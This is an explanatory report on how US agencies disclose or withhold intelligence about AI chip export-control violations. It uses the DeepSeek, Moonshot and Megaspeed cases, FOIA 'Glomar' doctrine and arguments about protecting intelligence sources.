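# How governments disclose or withhold evidence of AI chip export violations

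## AI chip controls and the agencies that enforce them

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial-intelligence chips to China, and its policy is to keep the newest ones out of the country altogether. When officials learn that a Chinese company has such chips anyway, they have to decide whether to say so, whom to tell and how much proof to give. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, the best that the US company Nvidia made. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported the claim and the official's refusal to explain how Washington knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment, so readers had no way to check the allegation.

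Even if the account were entirely true, it would not establish that DeepSeek had broken American law, or that anyone could prove who had. That depends on the export rules, which have changed several times since 2022.

### Which chips, and why

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the rules on chips. It introduced controls on advanced computing chips in October 2022 and added to them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

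BIS justifies the controls on security grounds. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could serve military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, including civilian ones. BIS wrote the rules to fit the wider aim. Since November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered, so officials need not show that the company works for an army.

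BIS uses a measure called total processing performance to decide which chips count as advanced. It is a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (the basic arithmetic of a neural network), doubled and then multiplied by the length of the operation in bits. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) lists scores of 15,832 for Nvidia's H100 and H200, which belong to the Hopper generation, and 36,000 for the B200 and 54,000 for the B300, which belong to the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia also sells Blackwells in racks of 72, called GB200 and GB300, and one GB200 rack matches about 164 H100s on this measure.

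Most of these chips never enter the United States, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The United States claims control over them under its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies worldwide, so a sale from Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia can break US law even if no American takes part.

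### Licensed sale, diversion and remote access

The most direct way for a Chinese firm to use a restricted chip is to buy one with a licence. This became possible in principle for Hopper chips at the start of 2026. President Trump had decided in December to let Chinese firms buy the H200, and in January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS had previously reviewed applications for the H200 and weaker chips with a presumption of denial, but now judges them case by case. It attached conditions, including that the buyer demonstrate adequate security procedures and that an independent party test the chips in the United States. Reuters reported that such conditions were still holding up shipments in late February. The government made no comparable change for Blackwell chips. Trump had suggested in August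 2025 that Nvidia might sell China a scaled-down version, but later reversed himself.

The rules became hardest to interpret for purchases by Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the company itself was in another country, such as Malaysia. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that included the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new scheme's requirements, which left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement for those chips still applied.

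A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had never lapsed. BIS reasoned that because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, the promise not to enforce had covered only buyers without a Chinese headquarters or parent. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the bureau had merely clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, disagreed. In a post that appears in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026), he blamed BIS's non-enforcement for making the guidance necessary. Some administration officials seem to have been worried too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms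 buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported their concern that Chinese companies had legally bought Blackwell servers through overseas subsidiaries.

Nobody has published a reliable count of those purchases. The Tom's Hardware headline repeated a claim of hundreds of thousands of chips, while NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* called the number unclear. BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using, storing and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that BIS does not define the term. The regulatory text gives BIS a decent case that the licence requirement survived. But a seller who shipped to a Malaysian subsidiary in late 2025 could plausibly claim confusion, and BIS's tolerance of the installed chips makes that claim easier to believe.

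Diversion means moving a controlled item from its declared buyer or destination to an unauthorised one. For example, a trader might order servers for a data centre in Southeast Asia and then send them on to China. No version of the rules has allowed this, but it is hard for outsiders to detect because it can look like ordinary trade. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips after the controls tightened, and the National Law Review article attributes much of this to data centres built to rent computing power to China. The article acknowledges that some chips were probably diverted too, but questions why anyone would bother when renting looked legal. Import figures alone cannot show how much renting and how much diversion took place.

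Renting of that kind is called remote access, which means using the computing power of chips in another country without importing them. Its legal status was in dispute before November 2026. BIS had once advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS qualified this advice in May 2025. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would train models for Chinese customers and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This did not clearly cover ordinary commercial training. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement* highlights another BIS warning,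 that foreign companies could be blacklisted for such work even if they had broken no export rule.

When BIS issued a new rule on remote access in November 2026, it asserted that the 2023 requirement had already covered part of the practice. On this reading, an exporter needed a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". WilmerHale adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its powers to remote access but never became law. That request is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prohibition had been clear since 2023, though it is not conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask for a statute just to remove doubt.

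DeepSeek might have trained on Blackwells by renting machines in Malaysia, without anyone clearly breaking a rule. But the official said the chips were "likely" in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That location makes the statement an allegation of unlawful export, because no Blackwell may go to China without a licence.

If the chips are in China, someone must have moved them there unlawfully, but their presence does not show who. Nvidia may have sold them in good faith to a customer that lied, and that customer may have resold them to a broker who supplied DeepSeek. The American rules apply to whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the goods, and several restrictions apply only to someone with "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which includes awareness that it is highly probable. An investigator therefore needs to trace the chain of sales to identify who broke the rules.

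### Who does what

Several agencies share responsibility for the controls. BIS grants and refuses licences, demands records from companies, fines violators and carries out end-use checks, in which officials check whether exported goods are where, and with whom, the buyer said they would be. The Justice Department brings criminal cases. The intelligence agencies gather and assess information about foreign companies and governments, but do not issue licences or prosecute.

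The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. A committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides which organisations are on it. The State, Defense and Energy departments are also members, and Treasury joins where appropriate. According to a December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee can add an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or modify one, so a single department can keep a company on the list against the wishes of all the others.

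BIS does not always write its own rules. It announced the remote-access rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describing the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

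Congress writes the statutes under which BIS acts, and it can also make facts public itself. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about technical help that Nvidia had given DeepSeek. The letter concerned DeepSeek's use of the H800, a Hopper chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Moolenaar's committee had obtained the documents from Nvidia.

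Much of what the government knows about chips is intelligence, which it gathers and assesses for its own decisions, often secretly and with stated uncertainty. An example is the judgement that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, where "probably" is part of the judgement. Evidence is information that someone outside the agency, such as a court or a partner state, can examine and test. Nvidia's record of a sale to a named customer is evidence because a defence lawyer can check it against the shipping papers. Sources and methods are the people, intercepts, devices and techniques that produce intelligence. In a hypothetical case, a technician in a Chinese data centre who photographed the serial numbers on its servers would be a source. Publishing the photograph would give the public something to test, but it would also help the company identify the technician.

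### One suspicion, step by step

The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives an unusually full public account of one inquiry, into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with AI infrastructure in Malaysia. The agencies issued their own version of events under criticism, but it is specific about dates.

In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. At this stage, officials decide whether to share their suspicions. They can warn the manufacturer, alert a foreign government or tell a reporter, but any of these disclosures may lead the suspect to move the chips and paperwork. They can also keep watching without telling anyone.

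In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The request disclosed to Nvidia that the government was interested in this customer. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The two departments do not say whether anyone had asked Nvidia to do so.

That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. By then, both the Singaporean government and Megaspeed knew of BIS's interest in the company. Such checks need the host country's cooperation, so someone has to decide how much to tell the host before the visit produces any evidence.

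Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The government ordinarily says nothing about a criminal case until there are charges. The two departments acknowledged that they don't usually comment on open investigations, but they made an exception on 17 November 2026, after a week of heavy press attention, saying they wanted to give the facts and correct inaccurate reporting. Two days earlier, MeriTalk reported, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. By then, at least 22 months had passed since the inquiry began. The departments announced no charge against Megaspeed and promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any.

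By the departments' count, the Trump administration had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. An unsealed indictment makes the government's allegations public, and the defence can challenge them at trial.

Blacklisting is quicker, and it has to be public because exporters need to know which companies to avoid. Commerce put Megaspeed and six affiliated entities on the Entity List over concerns about diversion to China. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that BIS now reviews any application to supply them with a presumption of denial. McGuire objected that Commerce had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods and which it had applied to Chinese companies in similar cases. According to the article,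 the worldwide rule on advanced chips covers Megaspeed anyway, so the omission matters mainly for weaker chips and networking parts. After the listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise the country's data-centre operators not to provide the seven companies with infrastructure, space or services.

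## Forms of disclosure, from leak to published proof

Malaysia's trade ministry could act against Megaspeed because the US government had published a listing under its own name. Officials often commit themselves to much less. Disclosure means any deliberate release of intelligence, or of a claim based on it, to people outside government or to another government. Forms of disclosure differ in how far the government commits itself and in how much other people can check. When a government commits itself further, other people can usually check more, but the exceptions matter for the cases of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models.

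### From silence to published proof

An agency commits itself least when it refuses to comment. It gives outsiders nothing to verify, makes no claim that could turn out to be wrong, and keeps its sources hidden. But refusal protects a secret only if the agency is consistent. If Commerce denied every false story about smuggled chips and declined to comment on the true ones, reporters would soon learn to treat a refusal as confirmation.

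A leak is a release of government information to the press without formal authorisation, or with authorisation that the government hides. Sometimes a reporter sees the document itself, as Reuters did with an April 2026 State Department cable. The cable ordered a global push to draw attention to Chinese companies, including Moonshot, that the department accused of stealing from American AI labs, Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen reported. Readers had to trust Reuters that the cable was genuine, and a genuine cable can still contain a false accusation. The leaker risks punishment, and the government can disown the story. Leaks can also expose sources that a spokesperson would have protected. According to MeriTalk, CNN's November 2026 reporting on Megaspeed's Alice Huang cited intelligence intercepts and a classified memo from Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

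An anonymous official speaks for the government, or appears to, on condition that the reporter withholds the official's name. The reporter knows who is talking and can judge whether that person is in a position to know. Readers get only a description of the official's job. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the news organisation has to publish a correction and the official loses little. Intelligence sources are fairly safe, since the official chooses which details to give. Outsiders often can't distinguish this from a leak, because they can't tell whether superiors approved the conversation.

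A named official gives critics, legislators and foreign governments someone to question, even if the official offers no more proof. An official who speaks publicly can still choose not to name the accused. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale, PBS News reported. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The State Department named Moonshot in a cable that month, but Kratsios did not publicly accuse the company until July. An agency can also sign a statement in its own name, as Commerce and Justice did over Megaspeed, which makes the claim harder to dismiss as one person's opinion.

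In a closed briefing, officials show classified material to selected people, such as members of Congress, who are not allowed to repeat it. These people can ask questions and may see parts of the underlying reports, so they can check more than readers of a named statement can. The public can't check any of the evidence and may never learn that the briefing took place. If the officials are wrong, they answer to the people they briefed, who may control their budget. Officials also reveal more about their sources than they would in a named statement, though to fewer people. A closed briefing therefore ranks above a named statement only if careful checking by a few people matters more than a public commitment.

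A formal listing commits the government as a whole, because it changes what exporters may lawfully do. Outsiders can read the stated reason but not the file behind it. They can infer that the agencies that voted for the listing had enough information to satisfy themselves, but not where it came from. Those agencies are responsible for any mistake, and the company knows where to complain. Officials may accuse a company well before they are ready to list it. In July 2026, while Kratsios and others were publicly attacking Moonshot, an administration official called discussions about listing the company preliminary, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

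A criminal charge opens the government's claims to direct challenge, because prosecutors must eventually prove to a jury, in public, who did what. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes the alleged scheme, in which about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Bangkok company went straight to buyers in China. Prosecutors referred to the Thai company only as "Company-1". The Next Web (2026) reported that Bloomberg's unnamed sources had identified it as OBON, a partner in Thailand's national AI strategy. Other exporters, who would have wanted the name most, therefore had to rely on anonymous sourcing, one of the weakest forms of disclosure.

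Outsiders can check the most when the government releases the underlying material. Engadget reported that officials published a surveillance video of someone using a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off Nvidia server boxes, allegedly to put them on dummy servers and fool compliance officers. Viewers can see the stickers come off but can't tell where the real servers went, so even raw material needs to be supplemented with other records. Releasing the video also lets suspects know they were filmed.

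### Three statements about DeepSeek and Moonshot

Between June 2025 and July 2026, US officials made three prominent claims about Chinese developers and restricted Nvidia chips. Two of the officials spoke to Reuters anonymously, and Kratsios posted under his own name on X.

| Statement | Asserted | Hedged | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior State Department official on DeepSeek, June 2025 | Access to "large volumes" of H100s; efforts to use shell companies in Southeast Asia and to reach data centres there remotely | Shell companies: DeepSeek "sought to" use them | Whether the evasion worked; details of the shell companies; number of chips |
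| Senior administration official on DeepSeek, 23 February 2026 | Training of the next model on Blackwells | Location in Inner Mongolia: "likely" | How the government knew; how DeepSeek got the chips |
| Michael Kratsios on Moonshot, 22 July 2026 | Acquisition of GB300 servers; access to GB300s in Thailand | Use for training: "likely" | Seller, date and number; where the acquired servers were; supporting evidence |

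Pakistan Today carried a Reuters interview with a State Department official under the headline *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*. The official claimed less than that, saying that DeepSeek had tried to evade the controls but declining to say whether it had succeeded. "Access" to H100s need not mean owning them either, because Chinese companies could in most cases lawfully rent such chips abroad at the time. The official's most checkable claim was that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and related organisations. In principle someone could count the entries, but Reuters could not independently verify the data.

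An Nvidia spokesman contradicted the official, saying a company review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Three other sources contradicted Nvidia, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s bought after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 alleged by the head of another AI company. The official's claim of "large volumes" is harder to test because it is unclear what number would disprove it. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond.

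In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, published a more serious allegation, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged route. Smugglers had the chips installed in data centres in countries that permitted their sale. After server equipment developers had inspected the installations, the smugglers dismantled them and shipped the chips to China. Nvidia called such a scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips. The Information did not name its sources, so readers could not tell whether the story was a government leak or came from others, such as suppliers or engineers.

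The administration official who spoke to Reuters in February made the same basic allegation and added a probable location. But the official would not say how DeepSeek got the chips, and so neither supported nor rejected the story of the dismantled data centres. A later version of the article in Telegraph India called the official's remarks "US government confirmation", which overstates them if public confirmation means a statement on the record.

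The official also said the government believed DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. So if DeepSeek published a model without those indicators, outsiders could not tell whether the company had removed them or had never used the chips.

Nobody in the article, including Nvidia and DeepSeek, denied the claim. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls" in general. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said the next day that the ministry was not aware of the circumstances. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, was already treating the claim as settled when he told Reuters that China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating" the controls.

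Kratsios made his allegations against Moonshot under his own name, but readers still had trouble working out what they were. In the wording that Quartz quotes, Moonshot had "acquired" servers with GB300s and had also "accessed" such chips in Thailand, probably for training. These are separate allegations, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that buying Blackwells was illegal but renting them was apparently legal. News reports blurred the two. According to the Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, Moonshot had acquired the servers and used those same servers in Thailand. Hamit (2026), writing for Anadolu Agency, stayed closer to the post, reporting that Moonshot had acquired servers and accessed similar hardware in Thailand.

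The difference matters legally because servers acquired and held in China would have been exported unlawfully, while for servers bought for use in Thailand, whether the seller broke the law would depend on the 2023 headquarters requirement. Kratsios did not specify which he meant, though he could have done so in one more sentence.

Most of the replies concerned his other accusation, that Moonshot had distilled Fable, a model from the US company Anthropic, to build its new Kimi K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that the official presented no evidence. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the accusation implied that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in fifteen days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast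 US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

Xian's objection is good but not decisive. According to Reuters, the US government withdrew Fable a month before K3's launch, so some people must have had access to it before July. Moonshot could also have used Fable's outputs only late in training.

Beijing's answers were also mostly about distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence", but did not mention chips. The embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", which covers the servers too, though it did not discuss them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). So the part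 of the post about export controls went almost unanswered, while the argument over Fable and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's threat of sanctions drew most of the attention.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

American law treats an anonymous remark very differently from an official acknowledgment when someone requests government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. There are exemptions for properly classified information and for information that another statute protects, such as intelligence sources and methods.

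An agency normally admits that it has records and then argues for withholding them. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found this impossible in the 1970s. It had used the ship *Hughes Glomar Explorer* to try to raise a Soviet submarine from 16,500 feet down in the Pacific, and had only partly succeeded, as Langbart (2024) recounts in *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer*. In 1975 the press reported the story and the CIA's attempts to persuade news organisations not to publish it. Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, requested the agency's records of those contacts. Admitting to having them would have confirmed the CIA's interest in the ship, so it replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any records existed.

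The appeal went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright compared Phillippi's position to that of someone who had asked to see a document containing only a yes or a no. Phillippi accepted that an agency might sometimes have to withhold even that, but she objected that the lower court had decided the case on secret affidavits. The appeals court agreed and sent the case back. It required the CIA to explain its refusal in a public affidavit, in as much detail as possible, and to let Phillippi challenge the explanation. The judge could look at secret material alone only after that, and only if it was still necessary. Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that the statute governing the CIA already exempted it and that the court was demanding needless procedure.

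The courts never had to decide whether the CIA's secrecy was justified, because the Carter administration acknowledged the agency's responsibility for the project in May 1977, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in 1981. Agencies still refuse to confirm or deny that they have certain records, which lawyers call a "Glomar response". The response works only if an agency gives it whether or not it has the records. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* argues that the CIA overuses it, because it lets the agency defeat a request completely without explaining why an exemption covers the contents of any document.

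A requester can overcome the response by showing that the agency has already acknowledged the information. The usual authority is *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), in which the historian Alan Fitzgibbon sought the agency's files on an apparent kidnapping, according to the Justice Department. The D.C. Circuit (2016) restated the test in three parts. The requested information must be as specific as what the government released before, it must match that earlier release, and the earlier release must have reached the public through "an official and documented disclosure". The requester must point to specific public information that duplicates what the agency is withholding.

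Even extensive news coverage does not meet this test. The Office of Government Information Services (2024), the FOIA ombudsman at the National Archives, explains that the leak about the *Glomar Explorer* was not an official acknowledgment, but that a CIA confirmation would have been. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) describes two later cases. The CIA lost a case about drone strikes because it had itself acknowledged having records on them. The National Security Agency won a similar case, even though the press had widely reported the partnership the requester was asking about.

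Suppose a journalist asks Commerce for its records on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia and cites the February statement. Commerce can still refuse, because remarks by an unnamed official in a news article are not an official and documented disclosure. The government, or someone in it, had nonetheless made the claim public, and Beijing's spokesperson had to take a question about it. An official who later doubted the claim could let it drop, because nobody outside Reuters knew whom to ask for a correction.

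Kratsios's post would give the journalist a better argument because he published it himself, under his title, and wrote "We have information" about the distillation. An agency might reply that a post on X isn't formal enough. FOIA Wiki describes a case in which President Trump's tweets about the FBI and the Justice Department did not count as acknowledgment, but that was because press reports had prompted them. Kratsios claimed that the government had its own information.

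The bigger obstacle is that one agency usually can't acknowledge something for another. In *Frugone v. CIA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit let the CIA refuse to say whether it had employed a man, even though the government's personnel office had already said it had. Commerce or the CIA could likewise argue that the White House science office can't acknowledge something for them, though a presidential adviser arguably speaks for the government more than a personnel office does. Even if the journalist won, the agency would have to admit only as much as Kratsios had written, and he wrote nothing about the seller or the source.

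### A name without proof, or details without a name

The best argument for believing a named official who makes a bare accusation over an anonymous one who gives many details is that the named official has more to lose. Within a day of Kratsios's post, experts were attacking it and a Moonshot employee was mocking it. Nobody could do that to the anonymous official who spoke about DeepSeek in February. A named accusation also makes it harder for the other side to stay vague. China's foreign ministry could say that it was not aware of the circumstances when the accuser was anonymous, but after Kratsios's post the embassy flatly denied the accusation.

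But when an official is named, readers learn only that someone in government is willing to stand behind the claim, and he could be sincerely wrong. Details can help people check whether the claim is true. The Information's story of the dismantled data centres gave investigators something to look for, a data centre outside China that passed an inspection and then lost its servers. Neither Kratsios nor the February official offered anything as useful. Details can also mislead, because they make a story sound more convincing even though each one is another thing that could be wrong. And they help only if someone can look them up, which is difficult when the countries in the story are "unspecified".

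Kratsios was about as specific as the February official. Both gave the type of chip, a place and a purpose, and neither offered proof. Kratsios's statement is stronger because he can be held to it. The anonymous procurement count from June 2025 would be stronger evidence than either if someone reproduced it.

Later reports support part of what Kratsios wrote, though they also rest on unnamed sources. A week after his post, The Information reported that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Blackwells and had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. In November, CNBC cited four sources on Moonshot's efforts to rent Blackwells in Europe, one of whom said it sought clusters of 8,000 or more. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia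 vetados* (2026) relays CNBC's account, in which one source said the talks continued after Kratsios's accusation and none said Moonshot had reached a deal. Both reports make it more likely that Moonshot relied on Blackwells, but they concern computing power from other companies. Kratsios had also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers, which is the more serious charge under the export rules.

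## Protecting sources as a reason for silence

The official who told Reuters about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips would not say how the US government knew about them. Governments usually defend such refusals by saying they must protect sources and methods, and often they are right. But only people who know the secret can check that claim, so it is also a convenient excuse when the real reason is different.

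### The argument, premise by premise

Protecting sources justifies silence only if three things are true: publishing details of a violation would reveal how the government learned of them, the violator would then change its behaviour so that the same technique stopped working, and the lost source would be worth more than whatever the publicity achieved.

How much a detail reveals about its source depends mostly on how many people knew it. Suppose BIS announced that 400 GB300 servers had reached a particular building in Inner Mongolia on 3 March. A satellite might have seen the lorries but could not have counted the servers inside, so the building's operator would suspect an informant. If only four employees knew the number, date and address, the operator would have four suspects. If BIS had said only that the operator possessed GB300s, the operator would have learned very little, because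 any of hundreds of suppliers, engineers and drivers might have talked. An agency that wants to say something can therefore often choose facts that many people knew, but the facts a prosecutor would most want, such as who paid whom, are usually known to only a few.

Targets do adapt when governments publish evidence against them. During the investigation of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that showed signs of mass graves. According to *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, the release alerted Serbian leaders, who went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. Germany could presumably still use its drones afterwards, but the investigators lost the evidence itself. Disclosure could cause the same problem in chip cases, since servers are far easier to move than graves.

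The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a harder case for defenders of secrecy. The Kennedy administration published its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba and won support for making Moscow remove them. In a March 1963 memo, which Carnegie and Carson quote in a draft of their book's theory chapter, CIA analysts complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The agency's director also circulated a damage assessment, which concluded that the disclosures had impaired American collection. The CIA was judging damage to its own work, so it had some reason to find it large. But even if it was right, few people would now argue that Kennedy should have kept the photographs secret, so disclosure was still the better choice.

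Sometimes the target doesn't adapt, or would have adapted anyway. Carnegie and Carson give the example of a country that learns of a satellite watching its nuclear site but can't afford to move the site underground. They add that disclosure does little harm if the target already knows about the collection method, or if a leak or a new technology is about to expose it. The February official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips. If he was right, silence would not have preserved that evidence.

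Weighing the value of a source against the value of publicity is the weakest step in practice, because nobody measures either and the losses and benefits fall to different agencies. If a disclosure exposes an informant, the intelligence agency loses years of work, while Commerce gets the credit for any blacklisting that results. An intelligence agency deciding alone will therefore tend to overvalue the source, and an enforcement agency will tend to undervalue it.

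Officials can also use a secret report as a tip, without publishing it, and look for ordinary records that prove the same thing. In the Megaspeed inquiry, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, which they could later show to a court without explaining what had first made them suspicious. This takes time, and it works only if someone outside China kept honest records.

### Overclassification, open facts and hidden mistakes

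Officials classify too much partly because releasing a damaging secret may end their careers, while withholding a harmless fact will probably have no consequences for them. As Solicitor General in 1971, Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment. One lawyer's change of mind about one set of historical documents isn't evidence of how often agencies exaggerate, and a government can lose a live informant through disclosure in a way it can't lose a history. But the case shows that a government can sincerely argue before its highest court that disclosure would harm national security and be wrong.

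Another objection is that some of the withheld facts are available to anyone. If a commercial company sells images of a data centre, a government that publishes similar images reveals little about its own satellites. Agencies answer that official confirmation also reveals information. A smuggler who reads five rumours about his route doesn't know which one to worry about until an official confirms one. This is a fair reason for not commenting on rumours, but a poor one for refusing to cite a public record. The State Department official who cited Chinese military procurement records against DeepSeek could have listed the entries without exposing anyone, if the records were public.

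The most serious objection is that secrecy hides mistakes as well as sources. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, citing an eyewitness he did not name. The eyewitness, an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball, had invented the story, and American analysts knew his account mainly through German intelligence. Naming him could have endangered his relatives in Iraq, but the secrecy also kept his story from people who could have contradicted it, and investigators discredited it only after the invasion.

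A false claim about Blackwells in Inner Mongolia would be less disastrous than that, but it could persist in the same way. DeepSeek might deny it, but readers would expect a denial whether or not the claim was true. Officials can reduce the risk, without showing the public any evidence, by having someone outside the collecting agency with no stake in the case examine the raw report before anyone makes a public claim.

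### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson develop the argument in more detail than anyone else cited here and examine more closely when it fails. They call information sensitive if its wide release would let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt whoever released it. They call that harm the adaptation cost. Disclosure may also bring an incrimination benefit, the political gain from showing that a rival broke the rules (or that the state itself did not). A state faces a disclosure dilemma only when both are substantial. A state that discovers an ally cheating usually doesn't want to incriminate it, so it can easily choose silence. A state whose methods are already known has little to lose by disclosing.

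A government can try to protect its sources by removing revealing details before it publishes a conclusion, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails. The practical problem is that a disclosure is much less useful without the details. Peacekeepers who hear only that someone has broken a ceasefire can't verify the report or look for more evidence. The political problem is that the state making the claim nearly always has a stake in the outcome, and it has removed the only evidence that might overcome its audience's suspicion. Carnegie and Carson quote the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks a recipient in this position can reasonably suspect manipulation.

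Sharing raw intelligence with close allies can help a good deal, but it is not enough. Carnegie and Carson point out that the governments a state trusts are often not the ones it has to persuade. The United States might trust only Britain and Australia with a raw report on a secret nuclear site, but would need votes from Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

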